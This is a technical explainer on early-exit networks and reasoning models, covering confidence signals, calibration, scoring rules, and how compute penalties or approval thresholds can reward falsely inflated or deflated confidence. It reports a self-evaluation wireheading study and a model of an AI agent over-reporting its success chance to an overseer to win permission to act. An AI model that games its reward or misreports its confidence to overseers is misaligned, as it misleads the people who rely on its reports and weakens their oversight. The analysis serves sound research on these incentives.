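# When a Network's Own Confidence Decides How Long It Computes: Incentives to Distort the Signal

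## How a network decides when to stop computing

Most neural networks do the same amount of work on every input. A clear photograph of a cat passes through as many layers, the successive stages of the computation, as a blurred one. Other networks do less work on easy inputs and more on hard ones. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) surveys their designs. Many of these networks estimate how likely their current answer is to be right and stop once the estimate is high enough.

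Suppose an image classifier has twelve layers, and its designers have attached a small extra classifier to layer 5 so that the network can either answer there or continue to layer 12. For one photograph, the extra classifier gives raw scores of 4 to "cat", 1 to "fox" and 0 to "dog". The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The designers have set the network to stop at 90% confidence, so it outputs "cat" and skips layers 6 to 12. A less clear photograph gets only 0.55 for "cat" at layer 5, so the network runs all twelve layers before it answers.

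Engineers call an answer from an intermediate stage an early exit. The layer numbers in this example are invented, but the threshold is realistic, since the network in *Efficient Adaptive Transformer* (2025) can exit after its fourth layer at thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95. Exiting early saves computation. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) describes "overthinking", where a network has the right answer at an early layer and later layers spoil it. In such cases, exiting early can also improve accuracy.

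### The same choice in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. It produces this text in word fragments called tokens. Each token takes computation, so deciding when to stop computing means deciding when to end the chain.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at fixed points in its reasoning and asked for its answer. The question was how old Allen will be in ten years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are now in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The right answer is 109. After 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, the model answered 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. Allen is 99 now, so the earliest answers left out the last step. The full chain was 1,060 tokens long, and more than half of it came after the model had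 the right answer. A system that stopped at 256 tokens would have returned 112, and one that waited for two identical answers in a row would have stopped at 128 tokens with 99.

A network in use can't check its answer against the correct one, so it needs another signal for when to stop. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DEER, which uses the word "Wait" as a checkpoint because reasoning models tend to write it when they turn to a new line of thought. At each "Wait", DEER makes the model give a trial answer and computes the model's confidence in it. If the confidence passes a threshold, DEER ends the reasoning and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning from where it was. On four models of different sizes, this shortened the reasoning by 31% to 43% on average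 and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

### Signal, rule and budget

The classifier and the reasoning model share three parts. The *confidence signal* is the number a network produces about how likely its current answer is to be right, or how uncertain it is. The *stopping rule* turns that number into a decision to stop or to compute further. The *compute budget* is the most computation the system may spend on one input whatever the signal reads: twelve layers for the classifier, a maximum number of tokens for the reasoning model. With *c*ₜ for the signal at step *t*, λ for the threshold and *T* for the budget, the usual rule is:

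> stop at the first step *t* for which *c*ₜ > λ; if there is no such step, stop at *T*.

A lower λ saves more computation but lets through more doubtful answers. Operators usually pick it by trying values on held-out data. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold at which the system gives up on a question it seems unable to solve, which saves tokens.

The confidence signal comes in several forms. In classifiers it is usually the largest softmax probability, the 0.936 of the cat photograph. Some designers prefer the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the labels:

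H = Σ *p* log(1/*p*), summed over all labels.

Entropy falls as confidence rises. It is 0.27 for the cat photograph (with natural logarithms), and it would be 1.10, the maximum for three labels, if all three were equally likely. A rule based on entropy therefore stops computing when entropy falls below a threshold.

A *halting unit* is a part of the network trained specifically to decide when to stop. Han and colleagues trace the idea to *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), in which a unit's output, between 0 and 1, controls whether the network takes another step. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a very small network for puzzles such as Sudoku that revises its whole answer in up to 16 rounds. Its halting unit learns to predict whether the current answer is correct, and training moves on to another puzzle once the predicted probability exceeds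 0.5. The network in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) can also use this kind of unit after training, halting when the unit's output exceeds 0.5 or when the network reaches the maximum number of steps.

Designers of language models can also use the probability of a trial answer. DEER averages the probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, use the geometric mean, which a single low-probability token lowers more. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.50, the ordinary average is 0.745 and the geometric mean is 0.704. The researchers warn that a score of 0.8 need not mean that the answer is right 80% of the time. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), for example, 44% of the exits triggered by a 0.95 threshold gave a wrong answer.

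Another method is to have the model state its confidence. In *Think Just Enough*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had models rate themselves on a ten-step verbal scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and ended the reasoning at the top step. Stated confidence needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it measures something a little different. On one set of competition problems, its correlation with a probability-based measure was only 0.33, so a model can be sure by one signal and unsure by the other. Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a probe whose confidence closely tracked accuracy.

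Confidence can be a good guide to when to stop. Hosseini and colleagues found that the accuracy a model gained by reasoning on from a given point shrank sharply as its confidence in the trial answer rose. One of their models nevertheless wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, and early exit tries to remove this waste.

A confidence signal has to work better than a fixed limit on computation, though, and sometimes it doesn't. Dong and colleagues compared a trained stopping rule with a fixed token limit for every question, with the same cap on how many right answers each could lose. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, the trained rule saved 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed limit saved 20.5%. In *SanSi* (2026), which studies a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, stopping at 0.90 confidence did no better than stopping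 after a fixed number of passes. Confidence kept rising after the answers had stopped changing, and it rose on wrong answers too.

### Calibration

A 90% threshold means what it appears to mean only if the confidence signal is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the network is right. For example, if a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). To check calibration, one sorts a network's answers into groups by confidence and counts the right answers in each group. Here are the counts for two invented networks.

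| Confidence signal | Answers in group | Right answers, network 1 | Right answers, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Network 1 is calibrated. Network 2 is overconfident in every group, and most overconfident in the top group, where the stopping happens. An operator who stops at 0.90 confidence expects one wrong answer in ten but gets three. Network 2's gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and their average, 0.15, is called the expected calibration error. When the groups differ in size, larger groups count for more in the average.

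For a stopping rule to work, the network's confidence has to be higher when its answer is right than when it is wrong, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. A network that got 60% of its answers right and gave each one a confidence of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to stop.

A false signal does more damage in an early-exit system than in a network that always runs to the end, because it stops the computation that would have exposed the error. If Qwen3-32B's confidence in 112 had passed the threshold at token 256, the model would have stopped before producing 109.

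Training can push a signal towards calibration if it scores the signal well. The standard example is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a true probability *p* of being right and the network reports *c*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

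The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *c* = *p*, so reporting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. With *p* = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.9 gives 0.25, and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30.

A rule that scores the plain distance between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, lacks this property, though it looks just as sensible. With *p* = 0.7, the expected score is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1.0, and lower is better. Training on this score would push confidence towards 1.0 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong.

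Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is also a proper scoring rule, but classifiers trained with it can still be miscalibrated. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence only on the data being scored, which here is the training set. Guo and colleagues point out that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by growing more confident about them. That confidence is justified on the training data but not on new images, where the network makes more mistakes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated.

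### Incentives and distortion

The overconfident classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied had no stopping rule, so their training did not reward stopping early. Their overconfidence is *miscalibration*, which means any failure of calibration, whatever its cause. *Distortion* is miscalibration that exists because training rewarded its effect on stopping or on reward. Rescaling the signal on fresh data may be enough to repair plain miscalibration, but an objective that rewards distortion will bring it back with the next round of training.

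"Rewarded" and "incentive" are technical words here. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that improves the objective, the number that training is set up to lower or raise. An incentive is that direction, and the term implies nothing about what the network wants.

*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) describes an image classifier that has a halting score at each stage and is trained with a penalty on the number of stages it uses. Higher scores end the computation sooner, so the penalty pushes them up at each training step, whether or not the answer at that stage has improved. The errors caused by stopping too soon push the scores down, and the final scores depend on the balance between the two.

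### Three arrangements

Whether an incentive to distort exists depends on what the training objective contains. Three arrangements cover most systems.

In **arrangement A**, engineers train the network first and add a threshold afterwards. DEER and the stated-confidence method of Kim and colleagues work this way. The signal may be badly wrong, but nothing in training rewards distorting it. The Sudoku network's halting unit belongs here too, even though it learns during training, because Jolicoeur-Martineau scores it only on whether the answer is correct and does not penalize further rounds.

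*Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts its own stopping threshold as it runs, using a reward that rises with the model's probability for its answer and falls with length. The threshold applies to how repetitive the reasoning has become. The reward favours short, confident answers, right or wrong, but it changes only the threshold. The model's weights stay fixed, so the model cannot learn to inflate its probabilities.

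In **arrangement B**, the training objective includes a compute charge, a term that makes each further step costly:

total loss = task loss + γ × computation used,

where γ sets the price. Han and colleagues explain why designers want the charge: without it, a network tends to use every unit it has, since that is how it gets the task loss lowest. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* added a time cost of this kind, and some developers now train reasoning models with penalties on length. Stopping early now pays. If the number that triggers the stop is also the number that people read as confidence, training can lower the total loss by reaching the right answer sooner, or by raising the number before the answer is ready. The strength of the second pull depends on γ and on the mathematics of the halting unit.

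In **arrangement C**, confidence is the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to summarise news articles in one sentence, using the model's grades of its own summaries as the reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure supplied the reward, the same model's quality reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, roughly, obtaining reward by controlling the thing that measures success. Their setup had no stopping rule, but any rule based on those grades would have stopped at the first opportunity.

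Training on confidence does not always create arrangement C. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models to predict their own confidence at points along the chain of thought. The target was the probability the model assigned to its trial answer. The objective rewarded predictions that matched this target, so it did not reward high confidence in itself. After this training, the models used up to 25% fewer reasoning tokens at matched accuracy, although the objective had no term for length.

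## How to work out whether training rewards a false confidence signal

Real training objectives often mix the three arrangements. The same confidence number may feed a proper score, a compute penalty and a stopping rule, which can push it in different directions. Writing down the whole objective and tracing the confidence signal through it shows the net effect.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write out everything that enters the number training lowers or raises. Include what looks like bookkeeping, such as whether the losses of several steps add up.
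2. List every path by which a change in the confidence signal changes that number.
3. For each path, hold the answer and its true chance of being right fixed, move the signal alone, and check whether the objective improves. If it does, the path pays without a better answer.

Then add the paths up, because a proper score may outweigh a small saving elsewhere. In early-exit systems the usual paths are these:

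- The score on the signal. A proper score makes every false value costly.
- The amount of computation. A higher signal stops the network sooner and lowers the compute charge.
- The answer that training grades. If the network stops at step 3, training grades the answer from step 3, which may be worse than the one from step 6.
- The number of scored steps. If the objective adds up the losses of all steps the network runs, a shorter run collects fewer losses.
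- A reward for high confidence itself.

DEER has none of these paths because its designers added the threshold after training. In the image classifier with a halting score at each stage, the second and third paths act on the halting scores, but no term scores them as forecasts. Africa and Ting's summariser has only the last path.

### A two-step case

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A network has an answer after one step, and the answer's true probability of being right is *p*, meaning that the network answers a share *p* of inputs like this one correctly. The network outputs a confidence *r*, called its report. If *r* is at least the threshold τ, the network stops. Otherwise it runs a second step at a penalty λ, outputs a new report and stops regardless of its value. (Earlier, λ stood for the threshold. From here on it is the penalty for a step.) Training applies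 the Brier score to the final report only. *B* is the expected Brier loss after the second step.

The two possible courses have these expected costs:

> stop and report *r*: (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)
>
> continue: λ + *B*

Let *G* = *p*(1 − *p*) − *B* be the gain from the second step, the amount by which it lowers the expected Brier loss of an honest report (*r* = *p*).

Suppose *p* is below τ. An honest report then sends the network on to the second step. To stop, the network has to report at least τ, and the cheapest such report is τ itself, since the penalty grows with the distance from *p*. So over-reporting pays when (τ − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) < λ + *B*, which simplifies to

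> (τ − *p*)² < λ − *G*.

The left side is the penalty for the false report, and the right side is the net gain from stopping, which is the penalty for the step minus the improvement the step would have brought.

Suppose τ = 0.9, *p* = 0.7, *B* = 0.16 and λ = 0.10, so *G* = 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05. A false report of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and an honest report gives 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26, so training rewards the false report. With λ = 0.08, the honest report's loss falls to 0.24, and training rewards it instead. The two losses are equal at λ = 0.09.

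With λ = 0.10, the network would do better than under either option if it could stop and still report 0.7, which would give an objective of 0.21. The stopping rule excludes this because the same number is both the reported confidence and the signal that decides when to stop, and 0.7 doesn't meet the threshold. Stopping here still gives a lower objective than continuing, so the network does best by falsely reporting a confidence that meets the threshold.

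*G* has a counterpart in the theory of scoring rules. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) considered a forecaster who can put effort into gathering more evidence before reporting, and measured the value of the evidence by the expected rise in the forecaster's score. For the Brier score, this rise equals the variance of the updated probability if the evidence refines the estimate without changing the answer. In the example, *B* = 0.16 results if the second step raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.90 in five cases out of nine and lowers it to 0.45 in the other four. If further computation also corrects answers, the gain is larger.

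The value of evidence and the loss from a false report both depend on the scoring rule. In the same five-in-nine example, training rewards over-reporting only when λ exceeds about 0.28 with cross-entropy, compared with 0.09 with the Brier score. Most of this difference is scale, because cross-entropy losses are larger numbers. Whether a per-step penalty of 0.10 is high or low therefore depends on the scoring rule used with it.

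A report can differ from the true probability by at most the square root of λ − *G*. In the example with λ = 0.10, if *G* were 0.05 for every answer, that limit would be 0.22. Training would then reward a report of exactly 0.90 for all answers with a true probability between 0.68 and 0.90, and would not distort reports for less likely answers. A tester can look for this cluster of reports at the threshold.

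The number of scored steps is the easiest path to overlook. Suppose the same network has no compute penalty (λ = 0), but training adds up the Brier losses of both reports when it runs both steps. Continuing honestly then gives a loss of 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, while the false report of 0.90 still gives 0.25. Over-reporting lowers the loss by 0.12 because summing the losses penalizes the second step, as a compute penalty would.

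### Under-reporting to get more computation

Training can also reward the network for reporting too little confidence in a good answer. Suppose *p* = 0.92, τ is still 0.9, and the penalty λ for a second step is 0.03. Suppose also that the second step would leave an expected loss of only *B* = 0.02, for instance by raising the chance of a right answer to about 0.98. If the network honestly reports 0.92, it stops, with an expected loss of 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. If it reports less than 0.9, it takes the second step, and the expected total is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. Training therefore favors the false report, because it is the only way to get the extra computation.

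Training does not penalize a falsely low first report, because it scores only the final one. First reports of 0.89 and 0.10 therefore have the same effect on the objective, and the condition for under-reporting is *G* > λ, with no penalty term. An operator would notice a higher compute bill and first-step confidences that run too low, but the final reports would look fine.

Training can also push the stopping signal upwards when no term scores it. Suppose the network has a separate halting unit, and training applies the Brier score to an honest answer probability elsewhere in the network. At *p* = 0.7 and λ = 0.08, the values at which the scored signal stayed honest, stopping now gives an expected loss of 0.21 and continuing gives 0.24. Training rewards a high halting value whenever λ > *G*, however far that value is from *p*.

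Such a halting value can still be a good guide to when to stop. It tracks whether another step would help enough to justify the extra computation, which is different from the chance that the answer is right. The gap is largest on hopeless questions. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right and another step would barely help, stopping gives the lowest expected loss, so training pushes the halting value up. A value of 0.95 can then come from a near-certain answer or from a hopeless question, and anyone who reads it as confidence will be badly misled in the second case.

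### Where the incentive disappears

Training can reward over-reporting below the threshold if the step's penalty, λ, is greater than its gain, *G*. It can reward under-reporting above the threshold if λ is less than *G*. The incentive vanishes when the threshold equals the value of *p* at which *G* = λ, which is the objective's own stopping point.

To see the size of the effect, suppose τ is still 0.90 and a second step always halves the expected loss, so that *G* = ½*p*(1 − *p*).

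| Price λ | The objective's own stopping point | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.96 | A report below 0.90 for answers between 0.90 and 0.96 |
| 0.045 | 0.90 | Honest reports |
| 0.080 | 0.80 | A report of 0.90 for answers between 0.82 and 0.90 |

With λ = 0.08, confidence reports stay honest for answers between 0.80 and 0.82, because the penalty for a false report exceeds the small gain from stopping.

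Distortion therefore comes from a mismatch between the trade-offs implied by the compute penalty and the threshold, not from the penalty alone. A mismatch is likely when developers choose the two separately. Matching them once is not enough, because *G* depends on how good the network is at each step and changes as the network learns. For example, a penalty of 0.045 that is right when the second step halves the loss is too high once the first step has improved and the second adds little.

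### Experts with a stake in the decision

Economists and computer scientists studied this problem for human forecasters before it arose in network training. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and holding it in a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the probability of rain and books the hall if that probability exceeds a threshold. A proper score does not ensure an honest forecast here, because slightly exaggerating the chance of rain lowers the forecaster's expected score only a little and may bring the owner a booking.

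Boutilier worked out every payment rule that makes honest reporting the expert's best choice. Each is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision the report leads to. The subtraction cancels that benefit and leaves only the proper score. In the two-step case with λ = 0.10, the network's benefit from stopping is λ − *G* = 0.05. If training added 0.05 to the loss whenever the network stopped, the loss would be 0.30 for the false report and 0.26 for continuing.

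Working this out requires knowing the stake for every input, and *G* is hard to estimate, but Boutilier's bounds help somewhat. If the decision maker knows each of the expert's benefits to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, and with a smooth score like Brier's, the largest misreport that benefits the expert shrinks with the square root of δ. The incentive to misreport is greatest at a decision boundary, where the decision maker is nearly indifferent between the options, so small misreports do limited harm.

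Two other results carry over. No compensation is necessary if the expert would make the same decision as the decision maker, which is the case *G* = λ. Keeping the policy secret weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because the expert can still guess where the threshold lies. Choosing the threshold only after training works better, because training then contains no stopping decision to influence.

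*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that reports its chance of success and gets permission to act if the report is high enough. The agent gets a proper score for accuracy and also values the permission. Under the Brier score, reporting *r* when the true chance is *p* worsens the agent's expected score by (*r* − *p*)², the same term as in the two-step case. In the paper's running example, the overseer should approve any action with a success chance above 0.4, and permission is worth 0.09 to the agent. Since 0.3² = 0.09, if the overseer requires a report of at least 0.7, an agent with a chance of exactly 0.4 is indifferent between reporting 0.4 and reporting 0.7. Agents with chances between 0.4 and 0.7 report 0.7, so the overseer approves exactly the right actions, but anyone who reads these reports as probabilities is wrong by up to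 0.3.

Their result also shows that a confidence signal cannot be judged only by whether it leads to good stopping decisions, because the decisions in their example are perfect and the reports are false. In their model, permission is worth the same to every agent, whereas in the two-step early-exit case the saving λ − *G* varies with the input and can be negative. This is why under-reporting occurs in the two-step case and not in their model.

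### When the decision determines what gets scored

In Boutilier's model, the mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the weather. But stopping determines which answer the network gives, and so which outcome training can observe. If the network stops, nobody learns whether the second step would have produced a right answer.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, studied this kind of problem. An expert states how likely each outcome is under each possible action, a known rule uses the statement to choose an action, and the decision maker sees only the outcome of that action. The expert has no stake in the decision except through the score, but can still gain by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely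 to make a profit. The current forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert believes the right figures are 1/3 and 2/5, and earns a score for improving the forecast of the chosen option. If the expert reports honestly, the company picks wind, and the expected score is zero because the expert didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

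Chen and Kash found the conditions under which a score is proper relative to a decision rule. Write *P* for the expert's table of probabilities, *Dᵢ*(*P*) for the probability that the rule picks action *i*, and *H* for a convex function of *P* with slopes *H*′. When the rule picks action *i* and outcome *o* follows, the score must have the form

> *H*(*P*) − *H*′(*P*)·*P* + *H*′ᵢₒ(*P*) / *Dᵢ*(*P*).

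Only the last term depends on the action and the outcome, and it divides by the probability of the action. *H* must also have zero slope with respect to any forecast about an action that the rule never picks.

For a network that chooses between stopping and continuing, let *a* and *b* be its reports of the chance of being right if it stops and if it continues. The score subtracts *a*² + *b*² for every answer, right or wrong. A right answer adds 2*a*/*D* if the network stopped, where *D* is the probability of stopping, and 2*b*/(1 − *D*) if it continued. If the network continues one time in five, a right answer after continuing adds 10*b*, but the network can gain this only a fifth of the time. The two factors cancel, so the expected score no longer depends on how often the network continues, and it is highest when the network reports the true chances.

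Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the same conditions from a more general theorem. They explain that an ordinary proper score fails here because the decision maker takes one action and so can sample from only one of the distributions the expert forecast. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the inverse-probability score to learning agents that see only the result of the option they picked.

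A fixed threshold breaks the conditions because it gives one of the two actions a probability of zero. Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper score, under which only the honest report is best, exists whenever the rule gives every action some chance. Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no such score exists for deterministic rules. The best available substitute keeps the expert honest about the actions the rule may take but does not constrain its forecasts for the others. The under-reporting example has a similar gap, because training never scores the first report once the network continues. Occasionally forcing the network to continue at random, whatever its signal, fills the gap for inputs on which it would otherwise stop.

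Early exit with a compute penalty would need the corrections from both theories at once, because each covers only part of the problem. The penalty makes the network's training loss depend on when it stops, as in Boutilier's theory, where the expert has a stake in the decision but forecasts something the decision cannot change. Stopping also changes the result being forecast, as in Chen and Kash's theory, where the expert has no stake in the decision.

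### What changes when the expert is a trained network

These theorems describe an expert who holds a belief, knows the rule and picks the best of all possible reports. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead takes small steps, which can respond to the signal's effect on the objective only where that effect has a nonzero gradient.

With a hard threshold, the gradient through the stopping decision is zero. If the threshold is 0.90 and *r* moves from 0.70 to 0.71, the network does the same thing as before. An objective can therefore reward a false report of 0.90 while ordinary gradient descent never moves towards it. Reinforcement learning can find that report because it tries varied outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the two-step case, training doesn't score first reports below 0.90, so nothing keeps the report at its current value. Random variation can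 carry it across the threshold, where the total cost drops from 0.26 to 0.25.

Designers who want gradients to reach the stopping decision make it smooth. Let *q*(*r*) be the probability of stopping, or the weight on the early answer, and let it rise gradually with *r*. The expected cost in the two-step case becomes

> λ + *B* + *q*(*r*) × [(*r* − *p*)² − (λ − *G*)].

When the report equals *p*, the squared term has zero slope, so the slope of the cost function is −*q*′(*p*)(λ − *G*). Unless λ = *G* or the stopping rule is flat at *p*, training moves the report away from *p*, upwards if the step's penalty λ exceeds its gain *G* and downwards if the gain is larger.

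Suppose the network stops half the time when it reports 0.70, and each extra hundredth raises the chance of stopping by one percentage point. With *p* = 0.7 and λ = 0.10, the best report is about 0.74. With λ = 0.08, where the honest report was still best under the hard threshold, it is about 0.73. Smooth rules therefore cause a small distortion on nearly all inputs instead of a large one on some. Lovén and Tarkoma prove a similar formula for their setting. In it, the shift in the report is proportional to the steepness of the approval rule and shrinks as the score penalises errors more sharply.

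It also matters whether training accounts for the report's effect on the outcome. Suppose the network must forecast, after its first step, whether its final answer will be right. The chance is 0.70 if it stops there and 0.95 if it continues. If it stops whenever it reports at least 0.90, no report can be honest, because any report below 0.90 makes the true chance 0.95 and any report of 0.90 or more makes it 0.70. A report just under 0.90 gets the best expected Brier score, although it is about five percentage points too low.

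*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence what they forecast, such as a published prediction of a bank run. Under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never honest. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between that report's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation by experts whose predictions influence the outcome.

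Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a way to avoid rewarding false reports. Training treats the outcome distribution as fixed while it adjusts the report, then measures the new distribution and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this kind of gradient descent converges to honest reports. One condition is that the outcome responds smoothly to the report, which the example above does not meet because its outcome jumps at 0.90. Training there would push the report up whenever it was below 0.90 and down whenever it was above, so the report would hover around that threshold.

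The code therefore matters as much as the formula. If it blocks gradients through the stopping decision, the compute penalty can neither distort the signal nor train the network to stop sooner by that route.

Other assumptions are also shakier for networks than for people. Boutilier's expert has a belief separate from the report, so an honest number exists even when the expert states another one. A network may compute only the report, and after enough distorted training it may contain no undistorted estimate to recover. The expert also chooses each report separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for every input. If training raises the reports for answers at 0.7, it will also raise reports for similar inputs, including some for which a false report does not increase the reward. The reports should therefore cluster less neatly at the threshold.

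The last assumption is about *p*, because training responds to how often the network is right on its training data. When a large classifier has nearly memorised its training images, *p* is close to 1 and an accurate confidence signal already passes the threshold, so the compute penalty probably doesn't cause its overconfidence on new images. The incentive to distort the signal matters when the network keeps making errors during training, as in reinforcement learning on problems it still often gets wrong.

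## Confidence thresholds added after training, and how overconfident they are

A network can be confidently wrong at an early exit even if nothing in its training rewards stopping. In arrangement A, where engineers add the threshold after training, any such overconfidence is miscalibration. It is the baseline for judging distortion, because a compute penalty has distorted a signal only if the signal is worse than it would have been without the penalty. The baseline can be bad. In one test, a confidence threshold cut a model's score on programming problems from 90% to 47%.

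Image classifiers with early exits usually belong to arrangement A, even though the exits learn with the rest of the network. *SQUAD* (2026) describes the usual training loss, a weighted sum of the losses of all exits. Every exit runs on every training example, so higher confidence at layer 4 doesn't skip any later layers or remove their losses from the sum.

### Deep networks and weak early layers

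Part of the overconfidence is the ordinary kind that Guo and colleagues found in large classifiers. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, measured it in MSDNet, an image network built for early exits. They put a classifier on each of its eight layers and trained the network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The expected calibration error grew with depth and was about 0.10 at layer 6, where accuracy was 74%. A larger MSDNet was more overconfident than a smaller one.

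Early layers cause a different problem, because they make more mistakes and the network checks their confidence first. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) looked at the first 12 layers of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, on the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The first three layers did little better than guessing. Layer 4 was much better, but on about 12% of the examples it gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, the network would output those wrong answers with 20 layers still unused. Mofakhami and colleagues show the same failure on an easy photograph of a snake, which their network labeled incorrectly at layer 5, the first layer to pass a threshold of 0.75.

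A weak layer isn't necessarily overconfident. If it were calibrated and right 60% of the time, its confidence would seldom reach 0.9. But a weak layer gives more wrong answers that it could be overconfident about, and an early exit makes those answers final.

### Selection at the threshold

Checking a noisy signal repeatedly can create overconfidence even when the signal is right on average. Suppose that a network's answer is right 80% of the time at every step, and that its signal reads 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability at each check, for an average of 0.8. If the network stops when the signal reaches 0.9, its confidence at stopping is always 0.9, although its answers are right only 80% of the time.

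After one check, half of the inputs have stopped. After three checks, only the inputs with a reading of 0.7 every time are still running, which is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of the total. The other 87.5% have stopped at a reported confidence of 0.9, although only 80% of their answers are right. With ten checks, 99.9% of inputs stop this way. The 0.7 readings are too low by as much as the 0.9 readings are too high, but an input stops only on a 0.9 reading.

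Averaging the readings helps in this example. An input with a reading of 0.7 at the first check can never reach an average of 0.9, so three checks would stop only 50% of the inputs.

A signal that is calibrated at every step avoids this problem. Calibrated here has to mean that, among the inputs still running at a given step, those with a reading of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The inputs that stop at each step are then 90% right, so all the stopped inputs together are also 90% right, however many checks there are. In the example, the readings contain no information about which answers are right, so a calibrated signal would read 0.8 at every check and the network would never stop early.

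A confidence signal can pass an ordinary calibration test at a given step and still be overconfident on the inputs that stop there. Suppose all inputs are run to step 2 for the test, where 100 of them have a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of those answers are right. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 had already reached 0.9 at step 1, where they would normally stop. Two high readings are better evidence than one, so perhaps 57 of those 60 are right at step 2. That leaves 33 right answers among the 40 inputs that would normally stop at step 2, or 82.5%.

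Kim and colleagues compared two checking frequencies by running the reasoning model QwQ-32B three times on each of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When they asked for the model's confidence every 1,000 tokens, about 12 times per problem, it got 77.8% right. When they asked every 100 tokens, about 91 times per problem, it got 74.4% right and its reasoning was 11% shorter. Selection would lower accuracy as checks become more frequent, but the difference here is only three answers out of 90.

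### Repairing the signal without retraining

*Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2023) added two corrections for overconfidence to a trained MSDNet. Each network had a fixed average amount of computation per image, but could use more on some images in a batch than on others.

Their first repair is a Laplace approximation. It replaces the single set of weights in an exit's final layer with a bell curve of plausible weights, centred on the trained values and wide where the training data leave them uncertain. The exit uses this distribution to draw many samples of its raw scores, converts each sample into probabilities and averages them. If one sample gives "cat" 0.99 and another gives it 0.61, the exit reports 0.80. On unfamiliar images the samples differ more, so the confidence falls further. The researchers also rescaled each exit's scores, using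 held-out images to choose the settings.

They then averaged the predictions of all the exits reached so far, giving later exits more weight. The network already computes these predictions to decide whether to stop, so averaging them adds almost no computation. This resembles the running average in the coin-flip example, except that the exits share most of their computation and so tend to make the same mistakes.

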